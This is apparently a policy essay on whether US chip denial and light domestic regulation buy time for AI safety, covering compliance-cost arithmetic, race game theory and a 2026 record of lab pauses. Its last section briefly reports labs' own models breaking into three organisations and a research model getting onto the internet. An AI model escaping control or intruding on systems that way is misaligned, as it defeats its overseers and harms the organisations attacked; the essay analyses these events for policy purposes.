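### Converting compute into days

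A lab's loss is easier to judge in days. The formula that turns a compute ratio into a lag works here too, with g again the yearly growth in effective compute. A rule that takes away a share c of a lab's compute leaves it with 1 − c, so the ratio it has to make up is 1/(1 − c). The lost time, in years, is:

lost time = ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln(g)

With fivefold annual growth, a 2% cost delays a lab by 0.0202 / 1.609 = 0.0126 years, or about five days. With tenfold growth, the delay is about three days. The lab stays that far behind where it would have been, but the gap doesn't grow each year. By the same formula, at fivefold growth, cutting a 10-to-1 advantage to 2-to-1 shortens the lead by a full year, about 80 times the loss from the 2% cost.

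A delay written into law is already in months, so a compulsory three-month hold shortens the lead by up to three months at any growth rate. The table compares the time lost under several rules with the 17-month lead that a 10-to-1 compute advantage implies at fivefold annual growth. It also compares that time with the gaps CAISI measured, which were eight months for DeepSeek V4 and four months for GLM-5.2's cyber ability.

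| Cost to an American lab | Lost time | Share of a 17-month lead | Share of an 8-month gap | Share of a 4-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of compute | 5 days | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% of compute | 24 days | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 30-day review | 30 days | 6% | 12% | 25% |
| 30% of compute | 81 days | 15% | 33% | 66% |
| 3-month hold | 91 days | 17% | 38% | 75% |
| 6-month hold | 183 days | 35% | 75% | 150% |

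The kind of rule matters much more than whether there is one. A rule would have to take a third of a lab's compute to use up as much of the lead as a three-month hold, and existing state laws take far less. But a single 30-day review could use up six times as much of the lead as everything in Alexander's estimate combined.

Whether stricter rules would use up the lead also depends on its size. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, written while China's generative AI rules were still a draft, argued that the American lead was big enough for the US to adopt guardrails even if they stifled innovation. That was easier to argue when ChatGPT's best Chinese rival was, in the newsletter's view, "simply subpar".

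The effect of a hold also depends on what it stops. During a hold on release, a lab can keep training its next model, so its technical position may hardly change, though it loses sales and the gap between released models shrinks. Chinese labs that want to distill the new model also have to wait. A hold on development or internal use stops the work itself. The FRONTIER Act would allow both kinds, and a 45-day order followed by a 90-day one would last longer than the four-month gap. But each order would bind one developer, so if another American lab were only weeks behind, the country's lead would shrink by those weeks.

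### Friction

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points but disagrees with his conclusion. He thinks the 2% figure holds only if safety work is separate from everything else a lab does, and that no organisation works like that. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, and in his view it slows the business by far more than that. He also doubts that the young researchers labs compete for want more compliance work.

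Alexander's figure already includes some friction, because the people he asked multiplied the direct cost by ten. Multiplying the total by ten again would give 20%, or 51 days at fivefold growth. Losing that much time would be serious if the lead were four months but tolerable if it were two years.

Krishnan's objection is stronger if compliance lowers g. He worries about the speed at which a lab tries things, and a slower lab learns less each year. If compliance cut growth from fivefold to 4.5-fold a year, the lab would lose 24 days every year, or more than two months over three years. Nobody has measured whether any AI law does this. Krishnan's evidence is an analogy with Facebook, and he concedes that the company presumably thinks its lawyers are worth it. He also notes that the big labs already spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring. A law that required the same work would slow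 them less than his analogy implies.

Krishnan also worries that rules only grow, and he gives finance after 2008 and aviation after 9/11 as examples. Alexander uses the aviation example to argue for regulation, because governments overreact to disasters and a light rule that prevents one may also prevent much harsher rules. Both of Krishnan's examples followed a crisis, so they fit Alexander's argument better than his own.

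The two men mostly disagree about which future to plan for. Krishnan sets out five uncertainties, including how fast AI takes off and how soon China could catch up, and sketches a decision tree. He expects disaster if AI systems start improving themselves, the race is close, and rules significantly slow American labs. If the United States has a lasting advantage, he thinks even a six-month delay might be fine.

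The formula supports part of this. If AI systems did so much of the research that effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, rules that took 2% of a lab's effective compute would set it back by less than two days. But during a three-month hold, a rival that kept working would multiply its effective compute by 3.2, compared with 1.5 at fivefold annual growth. Faster progress therefore makes holds more dangerous, while rules that take little compute still cause little delay unless they slow the research itself.

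### What compliance has cost so far

The evidence on compliance costs is poor. The closest official estimate for frontier labs concerns a reporting rule that BIS proposed under President Biden's executive order on AI. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the agency expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying, or 333 hours each. Three trade groups said that was far too low. The head of a crypto-payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even the higher figure is about 0.003% of a $25 billion training run, which the formula converts to roughly eleven minutes.

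Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that rules would require. He concludes that agencies may systematically underestimate the burden. But for the BIS rule, the one rule aimed at frontier developers, the chatbots estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. The first is below the official figure and the second is slightly above it. Rinehart does have good reason to distrust official estimates. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 such estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

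The estimates that run to billions of dollars are for rules that cover ordinary businesses. California's economists assumed that a privacy risk assessment would take a firm 120 hours, or $6,768, in its first year. The total is large because more than 52,000 businesses could fall under the rules. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* used four chatbots to estimate that AB 1018, whose definitions might cover spreadsheets, would cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. That could hurt a small firm but would be negligible for a frontier lab. Alexander and Krishnan both worry about rules like these, which slow the use of AI across the economy. Safety duties would apply only to a few giant developers.

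The technology industry's biggest estimate also doesn't isolate the cost of frontier safety laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA expects the federal government to gain about $600 billion through 2035 if Congress overrides state AI laws. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions.

Better evidence on audits will take time. Illinois won't require yearly independent audits until 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules.

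The evidence on delay is more worrying. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months during a mandatory security assessment by Chinese regulators. Later models mostly cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. To show that a well-run regulator can be quick, Abiri also cites American drug approvals, where the median review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and later reforms. But 9.9 months is longer than either of CAISI's gaps, so even this improved pace would be too slow for frontier AI.

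Companies can delay a release just as long without being required to. Amodei said at a CFR *CEO Speaker Series* event that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. A mandatory hold of that length would not have delayed the release any further.

Some institutions that are usually wary of regulation now accept disclosure rules, the least burdensome kind. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that light-touch regulation can address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. These writers are much less concerned about disclosure than about audits, approvals and shutdown powers.

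### Rules that protect a lead

Some domestic rules could lengthen the lead, because a lab can also lose months when someone steals or copies its model.

A security rule that used 2% of a lab's compute would set the lab back five days, while a rival that stole its best model could gain up to eight months. Counting only the effect on the lead, the rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of such a theft by about two percentage points, or four if the thief could get only half the model's value. Very strict security would set the lab back further, because researchers work more slowly in locked-down systems, but it would also protect more. The better chip denial works, the more a rival gains from theft, because it has few other quick ways to catch up.

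Existing law requires little cybersecurity from AI labs. Alexander considers California's SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity rule in force because it requires large developers to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models. However, it doesn't require those protections to meet a set standard. The statute's reporting duty is also as narrow for theft as it is for loss of control. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the best American model and nobody was hurt, the lab would have no duty to report the theft under that provision.

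Although a report can't bring stolen weights back, it could let other labs fix the same security flaw and prompt export officials to look for the computing power that the thief will need. Speed matters for both. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, while California and the European Union vary theirs with the severity of the incident. California shortens its usual 15 days to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

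An executive order of June 2026 makes it US policy to work with companies to secure their systems and protect American intellectual property from theft, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Krishnan thinks labs already have enough reason to do this themselves, since their model weights are worth billions, and that they guard the weights accordingly. But a lab that loses its weights to China bears only part of the damage. The country and other labs, whose lead also shrinks, bear the rest, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security.

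Distillation is harder to regulate because someone copying a model looks much like a good customer. Amodei told ChinaTalk that distilled models pick up the mannerisms of the model they copied, so a statistical test might identify them. He also said that some companies hide their models' reasoning to make copying harder. Such a test finds a copy only after it exists. Checking who opens large accounts would help earlier, but a lab that does so alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Requiring every American lab to check would remove that disadvantage.

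On security, light regulation works against chip denial. The US government requires a data centre in Malaysia to document its customers before it can get advanced chips, but it sets no binding federal security standard for the labs that use such chips to build the models China would most like to have.

### Abiri's case against deregulating to win

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives a broader reason to reject the third premise. He calls the policy of dropping safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and he rejects the three assumptions he says it depends on: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

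Abiri cites Stanford figures as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in about a year. Scores like these exaggerate how much the gap has closed, since two models near the top of an old test do about equally well even if one is much better at harder work. But CAISI's later comparisons, on more demanding tasks, also found gaps of only months.

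Abiri's evidence that rules don't slow anyone down is weaker. A British scheme for testing financial products cut approval times by 40%, but that comparison is with the regulator's normal process, not with having no regulator. IBM reported faster data clearance after adopting standards for where its data came from, which has little to do with testing a model for dangerous abilities. Abiri admits that badly designed rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law, which he says raised costs by over $50 billion a year.

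He is more convincing about uncertainty. He argues that companies can plan around a known review with a fixed timetable, but not around sporadic enforcement. For example, light regulation did not prevent the sudden export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that disrupted Anthropic in June 2026.

Whether China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, as Amodei conceded in 2025, depends on the length of the delay. With an eight-month gap, China takes the lead only if American labs lose more than eight months, and disclosure rules delay them by days. Amodei's support for the state transparency laws suggests that he doesn't apply his warning to them. A six-month approval process, by contrast, would leave the United States two months ahead of a model like DeepSeek V4 but two months behind GLM-5.2 on cyber skills.

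Abiri's first argument makes this problem worse for him, because a shorter lead would be lost after fewer months of regulatory delay. He would answer that such a lead is worth little, since rivals soon have the same abilities. That answer is fair if AI progresses steadily, but it fails if a few months at the right moment could give the leader a permanent advantage, which is why Krishnan worries about every month.

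Abiri's best argument holds either way. He writes that authoritarian governments don't have to build the most powerful AI if they can acquire and modify what others build. So a country that races ahead with poor security is also doing research for its rival. This is a strong argument for binding security rules but a much weaker one for long reviews before release.

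## What do models and experiments on races say about leads and caution?

The case for light regulation depends on American labs using part of their lead for safety without being legally required to. Game theorists have studied when competitors would do this. They build simple mathematical models of a race in which each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed, then work out what self-interested competitors would choose. These models can show what has to be true for a longer lead to make the leader more careful, and so whether chip denial would help, though they can't predict what OpenAI will do next year.

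### How much safety a lead buys

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes this model and then extends it.

In one model, several teams race to build an AI that would transform society. Each team has a capability c, its speed with no precautions, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down one for one, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

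Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins safely, and when e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. That would be worth almost s − Δ to it, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

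s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it stops where overtaking would start to pay:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

With Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. The second team is just behind in the race, with a safety of 0.2. Its payoff would be 0.2 if it overtook the leader and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stayed put, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader can't be more careful, because it would then lose the race.

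If chip denial only increases the lead, Δ, it makes the leader safer. Raising Δ by a quarter, from 0.3 to 0.375, raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.625. But in the derivation, e measures how much the team behind would gamble to avoid losing, and denial might raise it by convincing Beijing that the United States means to keep China down permanently. If e also rises by a quarter, from 0.6 to 0.75, safety stays at 0.5. If e rises and Δ doesn't, safety falls to 0.4.

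Δ is also the gap to the nearest team of any nationality. If e stays at 0.6 and an American lab leads another American lab by 0.06 and a Chinese lab by 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.06/0.6 = 0.1. Doubling its lead over the Chinese lab would not change its safety.

A defender of denial could reply that e differs between pairs of rivals. If the second American lab hardly minds losing to the first, with an e of 0.1, it would tolerate a leader's safety of up to 0.6. The Chinese lab would then set the limit, at 0.5, and slowing it would help until the limit reached 0.6. This reply works only if American labs regard each other's victories as nearly harmless.

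In this model, adding teams raises the risk of disaster because it shrinks the expected gap between the top two. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and e, the average risk is n/(n + 1) for n teams, or 67% for two and 83% for five.

Bova and colleagues propose lowering e instead of raising Δ. Under a windfall clause, firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less bad for them. Suppose the winner gives away half of the prize, and every firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents of its own. In the example, effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.375 and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This is a bigger gain than the 25% increase in Δ produced, and the clause also works between American labs.

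These results depend on the assumption that a team gains nothing from speed except victory. A leader with a big enough lead therefore takes no risks, because it loses nothing by slowing down. This assumption makes leads look more conducive to caution than they would otherwise. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops it. In that paper's model, two firms each earn more as their own technology advances and less as the other's does. Each advance by the leading firm adds to the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

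A firm in this position keeps developing as long as the percentage gain in profits exceeds the risk of losing them. If another month of development would add 3% to profits with a 2% chance of ruin, the firm continues. The two economists prove that competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would, provided that a rival's progress doesn't reduce the percentage by which a firm's own progress raises its profits. So even a firm with a lead so long that it can ignore its rival would be only as cautious as a monopolist. Such a monopolist considers the profits it could lose, but not the lives of people who own no shares in it.

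### Dearer chips and the safety tax

Chip denial also works like a price rise, since a restricted chip costs more to get. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how the price of compute affects safety when competitors split what they buy between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute spent on performance and safety, respectively, and s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B are constants. The exponents α and β describe how fast extra compute improves safety and performance, respectively. θ represents the safety tax, the extra resources a safe system needs compared with an equally capable unsafe one. When θ is high, a stronger system takes much more work to make safe.

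If compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − βθ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by 16% if θ is 1.5 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues therefore find that, between identical competitors, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Below that level, it makes disaster more likely because developers can afford less safety.

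Nobody knows θ for frontier systems. If safety gets disproportionately harder as models improve, expensive compute should help. But this result is about a price that everyone pays, and export controls raise the price for only one side.

To study unequal prices, the three researchers held one competitor's compute price fixed and lowered the other's. Unless θ was low, a modest discount made disaster more likely, because the favoured developer pushed harder on performance. A very large discount made a safe outcome almost certain, because the rival could no longer compete and the favoured developer could shift its focus to safety, with plenty of cheap compute to spend on it.

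Denying China chips achieves only part of that. It handicaps Chinese labs, but it makes compute cheaper for American labs only if the chips China can't buy lower prices in the US. In the model, the discount also goes to only one developer, whereas five American labs with equally cheap chips would still be competing with each other.

Helping the more careful side doesn't always reduce risk either. Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. They find that subsidising a developer usually lowers the risk if it is much more safety-conscious than its rival, but often raises it if the gap is small. Both findings come from numerical solutions for two developers, with no one entering or leaving the race, so they describe firms better than states.

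### What people do when they fall behind

If denying China computing power works, China falls behind, and a rival that is losing might take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave this way. They paired participants recruited online and had each play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

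In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 instead of 1 against an opponent who chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

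The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a 90% ceiling were no more careful than those facing 60%; the difference was about 0.03 standard deviations. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they raced.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns and found that the opponent's previous move mattered most. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis and about 2.3 times as high in simpler ones. The lower figure would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

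The finding in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied their odds of playing Unsafe by 1.34, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers stopped controlling for the player's opening move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to play it again. In the analyses that ignore how position and previous moves combine, players who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often.

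The experiment is only weak evidence that a rival denied computing power would cut corners. Players fell behind mostly because they had been careful or their opponent had not, and never because a third party held them back. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The players were also pairs of strangers playing for points, so they may be a poor guide to how governments would act.

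The stronger finding is that people responded to others' recklessness by acting recklessly themselves. If any finding applies to China and the United States, it is probably this one. If so, American labs that visibly hurry would give Chinese labs a better reason to hurry than the chip gap does.

### How long can a leader pause?

A country six months ahead may be able to stop for longer than six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or picking up knowledge the leader developed. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to pick up.

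Say that the follower's own research closes a units of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap G remains. The time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose the gap is 30 units and the follower initially gains 5 a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the formula gives 12 months to close it (δ is 4/30, and ln 5 is 1.61), compared with 6 months at a constant pace.

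Gan, an economist, calculated that diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress if the follower lags by six months and takes a year to catch up. He took both figures from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the Plan A proposal, and didn't measure diffusion itself. If a follower actually does most of its own research, a leader can hardly pause for longer than its lead.

Policy can lengthen the catch-up time by denying chips, which slows the follower's own research, or by improving security at the leader's labs, which slows diffusion. In the full model, cutting the follower's research speed by 25% adds about a month and a half. Halving diffusion adds about three months, but it is a larger cut, and a 10% cut to either would add roughly 0.6 months. Still, half of the available gain comes from security, which the United States currently leaves to its labs.

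Gan then asks how the extra time affects safety. His scenario covers the "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. Again following the AI Futures Project, he assumes that a single developer going through the takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The percentages in the table are only as reliable as that assumption, but comparing them is still informative. In every row, the follower races at full speed.

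| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance of catastrophe if the other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and keeps doing safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Cuts research to 5% of compute and raises safety to 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Raises safety to 25% of compute at customers' expense | 57% | 99% |
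| Makes research use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Caps the risk in any one month | 97% | 99% |

Nearly all the benefit of pausing depends on the middle column's assumption that whoever finishes first can make both countries safe, perhaps by building defences. If the follower finishes its own takeoff regardless, a year's pause by the leader lowers the risk by only five points. That is a problem for plans to use a lead for safety, because the lead doesn't prevent the follower from having an accident later.

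The last two rows support the opponents of strict domestic rules. A monthly cap on risk would lower the danger from 75% to 65% if the leader had no rival. With a rival, the cap raises the danger, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up.

But the fourth row is also a strict rule, and it doesn't shrink the lead. Labs would take the compute for safety from what they use to serve paying customers and leave research compute alone. In Gan's model, however, a lab's stock of chips grows at the same rate whatever the lab does. A real lab that turned away customers would earn less and could probably buy fewer chips the next year.

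### Several labs in one country

In that paper, Gan treats each country as a single developer, which leaves out the rivalry between American labs. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), omits the foreign rival and models three labs in one country.

Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on research. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan works out how much risk a month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. He measures risk as cumulative hazard, the running total of the monthly chances of catastrophe, and expresses the answer as a percentage of it per month:

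- Impatience to collect the profits accounts for 0.25%.
- Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds for the industry, which brings another 0.5%.
- A lab that slows down loses ground in the contest for the prize, which adds 7.5%.

A racing lab therefore refuses any delay that removes less than about 8.3% of the risk. If one rule set the same research share for all three labs, none would lose ground or be able to ignore the danger to the others, and they would accept a delay that removed as little as 0.25%. Racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the chance would be 47%. This case is closest to Amodei's idea of a lead with some months to spare.

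A longer US lead over China changes none of the three parts of the 8.3% figure, so these labs would race just as fast with a two-year lead as with a two-month lead. The figure does change with the number of American labs, to 5.0% for two and 10.6% for four, if each lab keeps its own compute and the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same.

One careful lab can't do much to slow the race. In the baseline version of Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' speed, and a large one slows them only partly. Gan also finds that the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, doesn't slow the race. Even if every lab had to put 25% of its compute into safety, the model's chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because the labs would put all their remaining compute into research.

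This result depends heavily on the contest, whose strength nobody has measured. Gan chose its strength so that the model's labs would spend half their compute on research. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of who finished first, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall to 12%. The contest explains between 39% and 91% of the difference between racing and a common rule, depending on the order in which Gan removes the two forces.

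The two papers together give the best theoretical case for chip denial. Under the common rule that cuts the danger to 6%, labs spend 0.06% of their compute on research, and in the two-country model a foreign follower would overtake them after about 14 months. Even the best constant research share that keeps them ahead of that follower leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe, including the danger from the follower. If the follower were slower, American labs could be more careful without losing the lead. But they would do so only if a common rule required it, so the argument gives little support to chip denial unless it comes with strict rules.

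### Slowing down without being told to

In some models, though, rivals can choose to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", slowing AI development so safety work can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising firms would do this without government help.

Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full and change speed at any time, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is final. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is below the threshold, but the danger grows the further the firm is above it. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

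If two evenly matched firms at the threshold both race, their profits grow at, say, 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, and safety advances at half the speed of racing, their profits grow at 5%. Keeping pace with safety is better for both when racing would add an annual risk of disaster above 5%, the profit growth they give up. In general, the added risk has to exceed (1 − g) times the growth rate of profits under racing, where g is the speed of safety progress relative to racing.

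Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing course alone. At intermediate risk, either can be an equilibrium, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing.

In this model, a leading firm behaves much as defenders of current policy hope, taking more care when its lead is longer, even without a law. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind always races, while the leader continues a chosen distance past the safety threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Suppose the leader is three months of full-speed progress past the threshold and safety advances at half that speed. Safety would take six months to catch up, so the leader can pause for that long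 only with a lead of at least six months.

This is possible because the model has only two firms, so no third lab is a few weeks behind the leader, and because the firms can see each other's capabilities. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until release, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a bigger lead before its rival noticed. American labs keep their best models to themselves for a time, so a domestic rule requiring them to disclose internal capabilities would help them restrain each other. Disclosure rules also delay labs less than other kinds of rules. However, Bova and colleagues report that in the 2016 model, teams that know their position in the race can end up taking more risk.

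In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome also depends on how strongly each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms might stop at once or might race until disaster strikes. Quicker detection of a rival's stop can then do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think both models might apply to the United States and China.

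Gan calculates how long an agreement between two countries to pause would hold. Capabilities stand still, but both sides keep adding chips, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a follower that secretly restarted would catch up. It would need 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The less time there is to react, the more inspection it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, inspection is no longer worth its cost once catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement would hold until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign. The pause in Plan A is meant to last five years.

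Gan says that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and to control of the future, so the dates are illustrations. The directions of the effects are more useful, and for chip denial they conflict. A follower with as much compute as the leader, though still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for the agreement to start. Keeping China short of compute therefore makes a pause easier to police. But a country that expects to do badly in an open race gains less from an agreement that freezes its position. If the leader could expect 55% of the control that the two would otherwise split evenly, the agreement would hold only until month 11, and at 60% only until month 3. None of these models covers the political question of whether Beijing would sign at all.

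## Do those who hold a lead slow down?

Current policy makes AI safer only if those who are ahead give up some of their lead to be careful. In 2026 the leading American labs slowed down several times. That record is short and comes mostly from the labs' own announcements, but it is the best available test of whether labs with a lead will do this.

### The country's lead and the company's

CAISI's 2026 comparisons put the United States four to eight months ahead of China. An American lab's lead over its nearest rival is much shorter. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one capability index. First place on the index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

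In 2025 Amodei suggested spending six months of a two-year national lead on safety. A lab that spent the same share of a seven-week lead would have 12 days. If it stopped for six months, first place would change hands three or four times, at the usual rate, before it started again. The United States would probably still be ahead of China, because the companies overtaking the lab would mostly be American, but the lab would have lost customers and staff to them. (The index leaves out unreleased models, so a lab may be further ahead than its score suggests. So may its rivals.)

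So no American lab can use the national lead to slow down on its own. Amodei answered that one law can bind all the Western labs. He also told ChinaTalk that even the threat of a law helps, because when one company looks much more responsible than the others, regulators have a reason to go after them. The threat has to be believable. It was hard to believe for most of 2026, while the administration was trying to get rid of state AI laws, and became easier to believe after the November midterms.

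If the US denies China chips to gain time to make AI safer, light regulation at home makes sense only temporarily. Congress eventually has to pass a law requiring the labs to use the time for that purpose.

### What would trigger the law?

Congress could wait to regulate AI labs more strictly until the US lead is long enough, the danger is clear, or something terrible happens. Defenders of the current policy rarely say which of these they mean.

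Amodei does say when binding law should come, which is when there is evidence of danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he moved from supporting transparency rules to supporting binding tests, largely because Mythos Preview had convinced him that AI models were now tools of "global and national strategic consequence". He expected biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after. He also worried that even the government's new interest in AI was at least a year late. By his standard, the law was due in June 2026, but six months later Congress had not passed one.

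He also thinks governments may need harsher measures than the ones he proposed if the most powerful systems later come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft. His one example is severe biological risk, where attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. He doesn't explain how anyone would recognise that change early enough to act.

Neither condition depends on the size of the lead. In 2025, Amodei, the best-known advocate of the two-year buffer, wanted the lead first so that the country could bear the burden of the law. He no longer wants to wait for it. In November 2026, when the gap was still measured in months, he argued that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other means of holding China back, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

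Waiting for an accident looks worse. The Hugging Face break-in was about as clear a warning as possible without deaths. Bills followed within days, but none had become law by December. Laws also take time to take effect, and on the FRONTIER Act's timetable, Congress would have to pass one about eighteen months before the danger arrived.

The president would also have to agree, or Congress would have to override him. On 26 September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Three days after the remark about brakes, he signed the White House accord on outside audits, so he accepts some constraints, but he objects to slowing down, which is what a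 buffer is meant to allow.

### What the labs held back in 2026

| When | Lab | What it held back | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | Open-ended | Its own tests of the model |
| August | OpenAI | Training meant for deployed models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same break-in |
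| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Its models' break-ins at three organisations |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Poor results in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |
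| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | No incident, according to Amodei |

The August pauses followed break-ins by the labs' own models. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's. Both labs' pauses concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, often inside a simulated computer system. The break-ins gave each lab reason to stop and check its safeguards, whether or not it held a lead.

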